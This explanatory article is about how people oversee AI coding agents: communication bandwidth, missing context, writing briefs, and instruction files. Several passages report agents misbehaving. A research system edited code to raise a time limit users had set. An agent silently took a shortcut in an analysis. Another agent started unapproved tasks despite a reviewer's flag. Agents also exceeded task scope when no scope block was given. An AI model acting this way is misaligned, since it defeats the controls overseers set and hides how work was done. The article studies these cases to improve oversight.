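# How people oversee AI agents: limited communication, lost context and the design of the work

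## What an overseer does before, during and after an agent's work

Human oversight of an AI agent means directing it, watching what it does and checking the result before anyone relies on it. An AI agent is a language model that plans and takes actions through software tools, over many steps, towards a goal a person has set. It can edit a file or send a payment itself, whereas a chatbot only returns text for a person to act on. The overseer is the person who directs the agent, can stop it, and is responsible for accepting its work.

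The overseer's job is hard because an agent writes and acts far faster than a person can read, and because it lacks much of what the overseer knows about the organisation, its customers and the history of the work.

### A coding session

In a hypothetical example, a developer maintains an online shop's billing service, which charges customers and pays refunds. Customers have 14 days after delivery to request a refund. The service calculates each refund, and a member of the support staff approves it. The shop now wants to extend the period to 30 days and have the service pay refunds under $200 without approval. The developer opens a coding agent and types two sentences asking for these changes.

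Her request goes first to the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, permissions and instructions. The harness adds its standing instructions and a list of tools (search the files, edit a file, run the tests) to her two sentences and sends everything to the model. The model responds with a tool call, a search for the word "refund". The harness runs the search and returns the matching lines, the model makes another call to open one of the files, and the loop continues until the model produces a final message. In this session the agent opens six files, edits two, adds a test, fixes a failure that its own edit caused, and reports after four minutes that the change is complete.

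The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text of roughly three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time. In this case, that text consists of the standing instructions, the request, the contents of six files, the test results and the model's own earlier messages. A fact about the shop can affect the next step only if it is in that text or the model learned it in training. The developer sees the trace, a record of the agent's steps, stated reasons and results, which the harness displays as a scrolling list.

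With so many parts in play, it is easy to credit or blame the wrong one. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, therefore take the whole configuration as the thing to assess and write it as

S = (M, H, E, U),

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which it acts, and U the person or institution that delegates authority. In the refund case E is the shop's code and the live billing service behind it, and U is the shop, for which the developer acts. The customers stand outside the formula, since they neither delegated the task nor operate the system, though it is their money. Zhu and Cai point out that a change in the available commands or in the feedback from the environment can alter results while the model stays the same. A model's good reputation is therefore weak evidence about this agent, with these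 permissions, in this code.

### What oversight is for

The shop's tests pass, but the change is wrong. When an item turns out to be out of stock, the support staff cancel it and refund its price. As an apology, they also refund the delivery charge for the whole order by hand on the payment provider's website. If the customer later returns the rest of the order, whoever approves that refund subtracts the delivery charge from it. Nobody wrote this rule down, but the developer knows it because she once spent an afternoon on a complaint about it. The billing service has a record of the cancelled item but not of the refunded delivery charge.

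Suppose a customer orders three items at $40 each with $10 for delivery, $130 in all. The shop cancels one item and refunds $50. When the customer returns the other two, the correct refund is $80. The service instead subtracts the cancelled item's $40 price from $130 and now pays the resulting $90 without anyone checking it.

Catching such errors is the most familiar purpose of oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) says that the idea of a person who prevents unintended harm comes from aviation, and the idea of a person who authorises consequential actions comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. The two jobs call for different judgements. For example, an overseer may judge that a change to the refund code is correct but still decide not to switch it on the evening before a sale.

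The overseer also supplies preferences and knowledge that the agent lacks. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* why this matters more with agents than with staff. A manager who delegates to a person can count on professional training, the unwritten knowledge that people absorb inside an organisation, and conversation to correct a misreading. None of these is reliably available with an agent. A new colleague in the support team would probably hear about the delivery charge within a few weeks, but the agent starts from the files. A harness with a memory or an instruction file can carry such a rule from one task to the next, but only after somebody notices that it needs writing down.

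Baum and colleagues argue that a person who delegates work to an agent owes an account of what it did, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) worry that she can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person better placed to absorb the blame for a failure than to prevent it. The two views are close, since Baum and colleagues base answerability on the chance to take precautions, and Passi and Singh object that software makers and employers often give users no real chance. The refund developer had one, because she knew the rule and could have typed it. A contractor who joined the shop last week would have had much less of a chance, and the shop that gave him the job would have more to account for.

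Mitchell and colleagues note that in ordinary use, all of these duties fall to the person who wanted the work done. She has a reason to want the task finished, but she also has to question whether it is. By their summary, the EU AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to watch for anomalies, guard against relying too much on the system, interpret its output, and intervene, override or reverse it where necessary. They argue that current agent products do little to make any of this possible.

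### Supervisory control

Engineers have studied this arrangement, which they call supervisory control, since well before language models. A person sets goals for an automated process, watches it and steps in when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop of nine experts, were concerned with power plants, aircraft and undersea vehicles. They describe a five-step cycle in which the supervisor plans the task, instructs the computer, monitors the automatic operation and makes small adjustments, intervenes where necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better. Feedback is almost immediate within monitoring, slower from intervening back to instructing, and occurs over long intervals from learning back to planning. Sheridan, in *Automation*, a short undated statement, lists diagnosing a problem separately from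 intervening in it. The 1984 report also notes that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything in a complex system at once. Ideally, the system therefore gives her only the information she needs for a decision and alerts her to conditions that require attention.

The name comes from an analogy with supervising human staff, who turn general directions into detailed action and report back in summary. The analogy is weakest on what staff know without being told, which is also where the refund case goes wrong. Baum and colleagues keep the cycle but sort its steps into three phases of an agent's run: specification (planning and instructing), action (monitoring and intervening) and inspection (learning). They argue that more of the oversight has to happen during specification and inspection, because a person who follows every action loses the benefit of delegating.

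### Four forms of oversight in practice

That argument rests on the structure of the task, and there is still little evidence of what people do in practice. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers by video call in July and August 2025, for about an hour each. All used agents at work at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve worked at the authors' own company, Microsoft, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the order of the findings partly reflects the order of the questions, as the authors acknowledge. A sample like this can show that a practice exists and how people explain it, but not how common it is among developers at large.

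The study distinguishes four forms of oversight. *A priori control* means setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent any task. One engineering manager kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another participant maintained a file that explained the code to the agent, and he considered this file his most important asset. A third had left nearly every setting at its default.

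In *co-planning*, developers work with the agent to draft a plan for a particular task. They question the plan, split the work into pieces small enough to test separately, and sometimes write the few crucial lines themselves. The researchers at first disagreed about whether co-planning was distinct from a priori control, but kept the two separate because configuring a tool in advance is a different activity from steering it through a plan. Participants found it hard to judge how much detail an agent needs.

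*Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent's actions or stated reasoning during the run and pausing or stopping it if something looks wrong. Participants rarely did this. Most never looked at the reasoning unprompted, and the few who did mostly skimmed it. When a run went wrong, some found it easier to stop and start over than to redirect the agent.

*Post hoc review* means checking and correcting finished output, and participants talked about it more than anything else. They ran tests, had a second model judge the work, or read the changes file by file in a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. They put in more effort when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line that went into a larger system, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Several used shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was right.

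The rarity of monitoring seems to fit Baum and colleagues' argument, but it is only weak support. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that their participants delegated small tasks. On production software, a run typically lasted between a few dozen seconds and a minute, though a few people let agents work for 15 to 25 minutes, mainly on prototypes. Watching a 40-second run has little benefit because the result is about to appear anyway. In a run of several hours, errors have more time to build on one another, but there is also far more to read, so people could monitor either more or less. Dhanorkar and colleagues leave longer and more complex tasks to future research.

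The interviews also show how the kind of work has changed since the 1984 cycle. A power plant operator mainly monitors a process that keeps running. A developer receives a finished piece of text and spends much of her effort inspecting it, which the 1984 cycle does not treat as a separate step.

### From goal to plan to execution

Each form of oversight acts at a different point in what Passi and Singh call the goal-plan-execution gap, the distance between what a person wants and what an agent does. The model interprets the person's goal and breaks it down into a plan, which the agent then carries out with tools. The person therefore delegates the choice of how to do the work as well as the work itself, and part of what they wanted can be lost in planning or in execution.

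A failure between goal and plan occurred in tests of The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Users could cap an experiment's running time. When experiments ran over the cap, the system tried to edit the code to raise the cap, but it should have made the experiments faster. Raising the cap made sense as a way to get an experiment finished, but it defeated the limit the users had set.

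An agent can also make much smaller mistakes when carrying out a plan. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analyses, such as labelling each video frame of a walking fly by whether a leg is on the ground or swinging. The lead researcher described an error that arises when data passes between two programming languages, where one starts counting at zero and the other at one. If the agent does not correct for the difference, every label shifts by one frame, but the code still runs without an error message and the plot looks plausible.

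A correct result does not rule out a gap either. In another task at the same laboratory, the agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the numbers fell within the permitted range. The team found the shortcut only when it went through the agent's steps. These are single incidents and give no rate of failure, but they show that an overseer who checks only the output can accept work whose method she would have rejected.

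The error in the refund case is in the goal itself, earlier than any of these. The developer's two-sentence request left out the delivery charge. The agent planned to reuse the existing calculation and remove the approval step for refunds under $200, as she had asked, and it carried out that plan correctly.

Passi and Singh identify four points at which a person can step in: before delegation, at the plan, during execution and at the output. Before delegation, the developer could have prevented the problem by adding one sentence to her request. She could also have caught it at the plan, if she had read "remove the approval step" and remembered what the approvers had been doing by hand. Watching the run would not have revealed it, since every action in the trace was right. The finished diff contains a longer refund period, a deleted approval step and a new test that passes, but no line about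 delivery charges for her to question.

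## How much can pass between a person and an agent

Communication bandwidth is the amount of usable information that can pass between overseer and agent in a given time, and it differs by direction. The refund developer types or dictates her request, then reads the trace, diff and final message that the agent sends back. How fast she types, speaks and reads limits bandwidth in both directions, and researchers have measured much of this.

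### Reading, speaking and typing

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute on average, and most read at between 175 and 300. Textbooks long gave 300 as the normal rate, partly based on tests that used short and very easy passages.

Some of those old tests resemble an overseer's work because the reader had to find a mistake. Students had to mark the word that spoiled the sense of each short paragraph. They read easy paragraphs at about 309 words a minute, and college-level paragraphs at 212 on one test and between 130 and 154 on another. Someone checking technical text for errors probably reads at a speed closer to these lower figures than to 238 words a minute.

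Skimming helps less than people might hope. Brysbaert finds no evidence that people switch between separate reading speeds, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it for a particular word. The reading researcher Ronald Carver had proposed five speeds, including 450 words a minute for skimming and 650 for scanning. A person who scans can find the word "refund" quickly, but only if she already knows to look for it.

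Audio doesn't get around the limit either, because listening to an agent's report at high speed would take about as long as reading it. Audiobooks run at 140 to 180 words a minute. Listeners still understand speech well at up to about 275, according to *A Lingering Question Addressed*.

In the other direction, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives 120 words a minute for an advanced typist copying a manuscript and 160 as the recommended pace for narrating a presentation. Most people type more slowly, and someone composing an instruction also has to stop and think. Even at 120 words a minute without a break, a person types only 7,200 words in an hour. A person can pass on far more by attaching a file, but only if somebody has already written down what the agent needs, and nobody at the shop has written down the rule about delivery charges.

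Code review has no figure as solid as Brysbaert's. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of developers who run several coding agents at once, gives 20 to 40 lines a minute for a focused reader and 140 to 200 for an agent, but both ranges come from a single blog post. If 30 lines a minute is about right, reading a 600-line diff once takes 20 minutes, without checking it against the rest of the code.

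### Two estimates in bits per second

A word count ignores how much each word adds to what the reader could have guessed. Information theory corrects for this by counting in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister apply the measure to the typist. English text is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, which gives

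2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that ten yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one of them. Variation that doesn't affect the text, such as how hard the typist strikes a key, counts as noise.

Zheng and Meister find similar rates in very different tasks. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded takes in the cube's starting position at about 12 bits a second, and a champion at memorising a shuffled deck of cards reaches 18. They conclude that human behaviour in general runs at about 10 bits a second, although the senses gather data about a hundred million times faster.

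Zheng and Meister's table also includes a figure of 39 bits a second, which Coupé and colleagues reported in 2019 for speech in 17 languages. That figure is higher mainly because the two methods assign different numbers of bits to the same stretch of speech. Coupé and colleagues estimated how hard each syllable is to predict from the one before it. Zheng and Meister's one bit per character takes into account all the earlier text, including its grammar and meaning, which makes each character easier to predict. Speed explains little of the difference, because at one bit per character a speaker would need about 470 words a minute to reach 39 bits a second, nearly three times the pace of a brisk audiobook. By Zheng and Meister's method, narration at 160 words a minute carries 13 bits a second and silent reading at Brysbaert's rate about 20.

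The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings behind the estimate of 10 bits a second "airtight" for conscious tasks, but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, 2025, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*). Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, calculates that describing the posture of 14 joint groups ten times a second, with ten possible positions for each, takes about 465 bits a second.

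Paradromics also objects that simple choice tasks understate what people take in. If a person has to press left for a cat and right for a dog, her response counts as one bit per picture, however closely she looked at it. Zheng and Meister answer a related objection by pointing out that people overestimate how much of a scene they see in detail. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a discussion of brain implants, Jiang (2026) accepts the measurements but notes that they come from behaviour produced through a natural body, and leaves open whether the brain forms plans faster than this behaviour shows.

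The objection about choice tasks matters most for oversight. An overseer who studies a diff for ten minutes and then clicks "approve" has produced at most one bit, but her judgement may rest on everything she read. Bits per second describe only her output, so words per minute are a better guide to how long the reading will take.

### How much agents write

Long and colleagues compare a human reading speed of 5.3 tokens a second with speeds of 33.9 to 46.8 for coding agents. The reading figure is Brysbaert's 238 words a minute, converted at three quarters of a word per token. The agent figures come from *TraceLab*, for which Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers. The developers used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their daily work between September 2025 and June 2026.

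Zhu and colleagues measured the speed of each model call by dividing the number of tokens produced by the time from the latest input to the end of the output. The median was 46.8 tokens a second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex, but individual calls varied widely.

Text reaches a reader more slowly than that, however. The count includes reasoning tokens, which the model generates while working towards its next action and which both products encrypt in their logs. These make up 36.8 million of the 90.1 million output tokens in the Codex data. The model also produces nothing while a test or search is running, and generating text took only 41% of the time that agents spent responding to requests.

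The logs contain 186.9 million output tokens and 2,783 hours of response time, an average of about 19 tokens a second while an agent is working. If reasoning takes up the same share of Claude's output as of Codex's, about 11 of those tokens are text for a person to read. By this rough estimate, agents produce text twice as fast as a person reads, a much smaller gap than the usual comparison suggests.

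In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each prompt led to about 10 actions and 2,400 words on average. The figures were roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words in sessions where a model rated the user as an expert at the task, and about 5 actions and 600 words in novice sessions. Long and colleagues cite the expert figures as what one user task generates, without saying that they describe only expert sessions.

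At Brysbaert's rate, the average response takes 10 minutes to read. Responses to experts take more than 13 minutes and responses to novices less than 3, so the people who are probably best at judging the work also have the most to read. If the agent in the refund session generated text at 40 tokens a second for 41% of the four minutes, it produced nearly 3,000 words, including reasoning. That would take about 12 minutes to read, which is not unusual.

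At the median step in Zhu and colleagues' logs, the model had about 119,000 tokens of earlier text to draw on, which would take a person more than six hours to read. An overseer who wants to know why an agent took a certain step may have to find the reason in that text.

### The share one person can read

Suppose the developer runs three agents and each writes 40 tokens a second for an hour. Together they produce 3 × 40 × 3,600 = 432,000 tokens, or about 324,000 words. At 238 words a minute, she would need nearly 23 hours to read it all. If she spent the whole hour reading, she would get through about 4% of it.

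The same result follows from dividing her reading rate by the agents' combined output:

readable share = r / (n × g),

where r is the reader's rate (5.3 tokens a second), n the number of agents and g the average number of tokens each agent writes per second. Constant output at 40 tokens a second is an assumption, and Zhu and colleagues' data show that it is too high for ordinary use. The table replaces it with the corrected averages.

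| Output per agent | Agents | Time to read one hour's output | Share read within the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens/s, constant | 1 | 7.6 hours | 13% |
| 40 tokens/s, constant | 3 | 22.7 hours | 4% |
| 19 tokens/s, average during a request | 3 | 10.8 hours | 9% |
| 11 tokens/s, the same without reasoning | 3 | 6.2 hours | 16% |

Her reading speed is uncertain too. If she reads at 150 words a minute because she is looking for errors, the 4% falls below 3%. If she only scans, at Carver's 650 words a minute, it rises to about 12%, but she understands much less of the text.

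All four rows are for agents that always have something to do. In practice, a coding agent usually finishes a request and waits. Zhu and colleagues found that waiting for the person took up 64% of session time, even with each gap capped at an hour. A developer with one agent that stops after each request can therefore read everything it writes, but doing so takes much of the time she hoped to save by delegating. She can no longer read everything once agents carry on without her or she starts several. How many she can keep usefully at work also depends on how often they need her at the same time.

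### Delay and relevance

A faster channel does little to shorten delay, the time between a question and its answer. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the median wait for a person's next message was 1.4 minutes, and one in ten lasted longer than 20.6 minutes. A typical burst of model output took 5.7 seconds. The human waits include time spent reading, thinking and typing, as well as time away for meetings and lunch.

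Suppose the refund agent had asked whether orders with a cancelled item should still go to the support staff for approval. The developer's "yes" would carry at most one bit and take a second to type, but the agent might have to wait 20 minutes for her to notice the question. Dictating a longer answer instead of typing it would barely shorten the delay, because twenty words take 10 seconds to type at 120 words a minute and 7.5 seconds to speak at 160.

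Delay can also give the person more to read. If the agent kept working at 40 tokens a second for those 20.6 minutes instead of waiting for the answer, it would add about 37,000 words, which would take more than two and a half hours to read. Some of that work might be based on the wrong guess about cancelled items.

Neither bandwidth nor delay determines whether a message helps with a decision. The developer could have settled the refund case with one sentence, typed in 10 seconds: "Keep the approval step for orders with a cancelled item, because staff may have refunded the delivery charge by hand." At one bit per character, that sentence contains about 120 bits, no more than 25 random letters. Bits measure how hard a message is to predict, not how important it is. The agent's 3,000 words contain far more bits, but she could not learn from them that a customer is about to receive $90 instead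 of $80.

The right sentence can be short only if the listener can fill in the rest. Jiang explains that a few words can convey a lot between people who already share a language, a conversational history and an object of attention, because the speaker only needs to update what they both know. The developer could have said "remember the delivery refunds" to a colleague who had dealt with the same complaint. The agent would need the full sentence, and perhaps also an explanation of where the service records cancelled items. Each instruction takes up more of the overseer's limited typing time when the agent shares less of her background.

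### Choosing what gets read

Under any of these assumptions, an overseer with three busy agents leaves most of their output unread, so a person or a program has to choose what she sees. She makes some of these choices herself when she opens one file and skips another. The agent makes others when it writes its final message, and so does the harness when it folds a long command output into a single line. A test suite shows her very little of a run, only a list of passes and failures.

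Long and colleagues make such a choice explicitly in the dashboard they built. A language model checks all the agents' logs for long inactivity, errors that stop the work, requests for input and reports of completion. The dashboard highlights agents that are stuck or waiting, and prompts the developer to verify finished work before she marks it as done. These are sensible things to show someone running several agents. In the refund session, though, the agent never got stuck or asked a question, so the developer would have seen only a notice that it had finished.

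The trace never mentions the delivery charge, so the most useful line to show her would have been the one about removing the approval step. Anyone who remembered the complaint would have put that line at the top of a summary. A model that has only the request and the files finds an edit that the developer asked for, and has no reason to rank it above the longer refund period.

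## Writing the brief: giving the agent what the overseer knows

The brief is everything the overseer gives the agent before work starts: the goal, the constraints, the background and the tests of success. In the refund case, the brief was two sentences long, and the developer left out the rule about delivery charges because nothing reminded her of it while she was typing.

### Common ground and tacit knowledge

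In conversation, people keep track of what they both know and fit their words to it. Clark and Brennan (1991) called these shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions *common ground*. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) explains that partners usually build it in alternating steps, in which one person presents something and the other accepts it, often with just a nod. A frown or a puzzled pause prompts the speaker to try again.

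If the developer had told someone in the support team that refunds under $200 would no longer need approval, she would probably have heard an objection within seconds. An agent starts work on whatever typed brief it receives, and she can't tell whether it has everything it needs or lacks a crucial fact. Brennan argued that people using computers need ways to seek evidence that the system has understood them. When a system gives poor feedback, users have to do laborious checks themselves.

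Bansal and colleagues also draw on a distinction between conveying information and converging on what it means. People can convey facts well enough in writing, with long gaps between messages, but they agree on the meaning more easily in a quick back-and-forth. This suggests putting the facts in a document, then using a short exchange to check how the agent interpreted them.

Some of the knowledge the agent lacks is tacit, meaning that people use it without having put it into words. The delivery-charge rule is a mild case, since the developer could have put it in the brief in one sentence if anyone had asked. An experienced approver's sense that a refund request looks fraudulent is harder to pass on, because she may recognise such a request at once and still be unable to list the signs. The shop would need to collect examples of these requests or keep the approver reviewing them.

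People often apply unwritten rules in the steps they carry out by hand. When a change removes such a step, the overseer can ask what the person did there besides the official task. In the refund case, she would ask the support staff what they change before they approve a refund, which they could answer in a minute.

### What each side has to convey

Bansal and colleagues list twelve challenges in communication between people and agents. Three concern what the user must tell the agent, and five concern what the agent must tell the user. The table applies these eight to the refund case.

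| Who conveys it | What they convey | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | What the agent should achieve | A 30-day period, and payment without approval under $200 |
| Overseer | Which preferences it should respect | If in doubt, hold a refund for the staff |
| Overseer | What it should do differently next time | Look for cancelled items whenever refund rules change |
| Agent | What it can do | It can edit and test the code but cannot see the payment provider's website |
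| Agent | What it is about to do | Remove the approval step under $200 |
| Agent | What it is doing now | Running the tests |
| Agent | Side effects of its work | Staff no longer see refunds that they used to correct |
| Agent | Whether it achieved the goal | The tests pass, but none covers an order with a cancelled item |

The other four apply to the whole exchange: how to help the user verify the agent's behaviour, keep that behaviour consistent, choose how much detail to give, and decide which past interactions to take into account. The list comes from the authors' experience of building agents and from earlier research, so it shows what can go wrong but doesn't rank the causes by frequency.

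The row about what the agent can do is easy to overlook. If the developer had read that the agent could not see the payment provider's website, she might have remembered what the staff do there.

### How much to specify

Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed over-explained as they tried to judge how much detail an agent needs. One kept telling the agent to use Python although the language seemed obvious. Too little detail caused worse problems. One participant described a program for a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent that takes this literally adds a stop at T, whereas an experienced developer sees that the program needs the length of the break.

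They also struggled to put their intent into prose. One participant compared writing a prompt to constructing a story. He had the pieces in his head but found it hard to arrange them so that one followed from another in the 15 seconds or so that people spend on a prompt.

In their experience, an agent generally needs little instruction for a problem with a well-known standard solution, such as adding 30 days to a date, but far more when the right answer depends on how the particular organisation works. One participant also warned against leaving technical choices open across a long project, because an agent may decide a question one way and hours later decide it differently.

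Stating the limits of a task can make an agent less likely to exceed them. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot experiment by Qu and colleagues, who tested Claude Code running GLM-4.6 on 76 paired scenarios. When the prompt ended with a block stating what the agent was authorised to do and what was out of scope, the agent never acted outside the request. When the researchers removed only that block, it did so in 17.1% of runs. The rate may differ for other models, but a few lines about scope take little time to write.

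Adding every rule the overseer can think of is less useful. If an agent follows each of five rules 70% of the time, and following one does not affect the others, it follows all five in only 17% of runs (0.7⁵). Abdo and Brom cite a benchmark, ANCHOR, in which the best system met 70.1% of individual constraints but passed every item on only 19.0% of tasks. A brief should therefore focus on the rules whose violation would do damage, and leave matters of taste to the review or an automatic formatter.

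### Three briefs for the refund change

The developer's original brief read roughly as follows:

> Change the refund period from 14 to 30 days after delivery. Pay refunds under $200 without approval.

A developer who has had a bad experience with such a brief may try to sound more careful:

> Change the refund period to 30 days and pay refunds under $200 without approval. Follow best practices, handle all edge cases and make sure customers always receive the correct amount.

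This version is longer but gives the agent no new facts. The agent has no way to know that the service's own calculation is wrong for some orders, so it would take the result of that calculation as the correct amount. A better brief contains the exception itself:

> Customers may request a refund up to 30 days after delivery instead of 14. Pay refunds under $200 without approval, so that support staff have more time for difficult cases. Keep the approval step for every order with a cancelled item, whatever the amount, because staff may have refunded the delivery charge by hand on the payment provider's website, and the billing service has no record of that. Leave the refund calculation as it is and keep all amounts in whole cents. Do not use live payments or customer data. Add tests to check that the service pays a $90 refund at once if the customer asks on day 30, refuses the request on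 day 31, and holds a $200 refund for approval. Also test an order of three $40 items with $10 for delivery, where the shop cancels one item and the customer returns the other two. The service should hold that refund for approval. You may decide where the new check goes and what to call it. Ask me before you change anything outside the billing service. Before you edit any file, restate the task, list your assumptions about what staff do outside the code, and show me your plan.

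The brief gives the reason for the goal because it helps the agent with cases the brief does not mention. If the purpose is to free staff for difficult cases, sending them an unusual order fits that purpose. The brief also gives the reason for the exception, since an agent that knows about the manual refunds may spot another type of order with the same problem. The paragraph on what the agent may decide saves the developer from answering questions about names, and the next sentence gives one case where the agent must stop and ask.

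The tests specify inputs and results, so either party can run them. Abdo and Brom studied how often people and agents fail to write such tests. In their workflow, a model checked each specification, plan and task list against a fixed list of defects before the next stage began. The model's reports contained 75 findings serious enough to hold up the work. The most common defects were technical claims without proof (cited 15 times), subjective success criteria (11) and checks that could not run as written (9). Nobody confirmed that all of these were real defects, and Abdo and Brom were studying their own workflow, so the findings are more useful as a checklist than as a measure of how often each defect occurs.

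Some evidence from outside programming suggests that agents follow concrete rules better than rules about manner. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audits an agent that guided people through personal reflection. In one study, 72% of the agent's replies kept to a two-sentence limit, and its scripted endings appeared in 98% of sessions. It was also instructed not to be overly agreeable, but it affirmed what the person had said in about a third of its turns. The agent also broke some rules that were easy to check, so writing a precise rule makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

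### Restating the task and correcting the plan

The last paragraph of the brief asks the agent to restate the task and give its plan, so the developer can check whether it has understood. If the restatement and plan take 300 words, the developer can read them in little more than a minute, compared with about 12 minutes for everything the agent wrote during the original run. A misreading is also easier to correct before any code depends on it.

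A list of assumptions can help even when the overseer has forgotten a fact. Suppose she had typed only the original two sentences and asked for the assumptions behind the plan. The agent could not have mentioned the delivery charge, which appears in none of the files. But it might have written, "I assume that staff approve the calculated amount without changing it," which the developer could have recognised as false. An agent may, however, list ten harmless assumptions and miss that one, so the brief asks specifically what staff do outside the code.

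One of Abdo and Brom's own projects shows how an exchange can fail when neither side checks that it has understood the other. The agent asked whether to keep the original figures in a book chapter or replace them with openly licensed ones. Abdo and Brom replied with a vague request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as consent and added four tasks to a plan they had already approved. A second agent reviewing the tasks reported that nobody had approved them, but the first agent edited the tasks and started the work within two minutes. Abdo and Brom later objected and had the agent restore the original figures. A one-line restatement, "I will replace the original figures in this chapter", would have given them a chance to object beforehand.

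Some developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study ask the agent why its plan needs two classes or a certain folder structure. One developer has an agent explain the specification and research the problem, asks it further questions, and then has a final agent condense the result into the prompt that starts the coding.

Working on a plan together can also make people trust the result too readily. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes an experiment on trust with everyday tasks such as planning a trip or making a currency transaction. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo drafted a plan in steps, the user edited it, and the agent turned the edited plan into actions one step at a time. The researchers judged the quality of the plan and the accuracy of the actions separately, because an agent can follow a good plan and still enter the wrong amount. Several of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants,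 however, relied heavily on the plan when they reviewed finished work and took a good plan as a sign of good code. That inference holds only if the agent followed the plan, which approving the plan does not show.

### Instruction files that stay with the project

A brief covers one task. For rules that apply to every task, developers write instruction files with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of each session. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain one, but experiments in 2026 found little sign that these files help agents complete more tasks.

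*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such files, and on 300 tasks from better-known projects without them. Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, while model-generated files lowered it by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other. All three differences are small enough to be chance, although *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) and *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cite the study as evidence that the files reduce success. The effect on cost was clearer, with generated files raising it by 20% to 23% and developers' files by up to 19%.

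The agents followed the instructions. When an instruction file named a certain package tool, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not name it. They also ran more tests and read more files, which partly explains the extra cost. Overviews of the code, which are popular in instruction files, did not help the agents reach the relevant files sooner.

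Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly opposite result on cost in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They had OpenAI's Codex make each of 124 small code changes with and without the file. With it, median running time was 28.64% lower and median output tokens were 16.58% lower. Median total tokens, most of which the model reads, barely changed. They did not test whether the code was correct, so the gain may apply only to speed on small changes.

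In a third experiment, reported in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran two agents 288 times on 17 tasks. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, and Codex in 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The sample was too small to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. Khatri examined several near misses and found that the agents lacked skill rather than information. In one, the agent retried after a login token had expired, although the task called for renewing the token in advance. A specific warning could still change how an agent worked. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt with the file, compared with 3.7 times without it.

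These experiments provide little evidence about the kind of fact that was missing in the refund case. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each task description with precise specifications so that the result could be tested fairly. Lulla and colleagues' descriptions came from a model that had seen the finished change, and Khatri used the description that accompanied the original change. In each experiment the agent therefore started with a fairly complete brief. Khatri leaves open whether a file helps when it contains a fact found in neither the request nor the code. The delivery-charge rule is such a fact, and the case for writing it down rests on a $90 refund that should be $80, not on these success rates.

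### When instruction files are out of date

Agents may follow an instruction file even when it is wrong. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the file prescribed one convention and the existing code used another. They had Claude Code and Codex add a feature to each. In the runs without further guidance, 90.1% of the agents' choices matched the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of them.

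Xu and Wu attribute this to how the text reaches the model. The harness delivers the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a command hidden in a web page cannot redirect the agent. The same training leads the model to favor an outdated line in the file over the current code.

One added sentence, which gave existing code precedence over documentation and asked the agent to report every inconsistency, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The sentence would suit the shop's convention of keeping amounts in whole cents. It could do harm where the file is right and the code is out of date, for instance when a team has agreed on a new convention but has not yet changed the code. Xu and Wu did not test that situation. The sentence also could not supply the delivery-charge rule, which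 is in neither the code nor the file.

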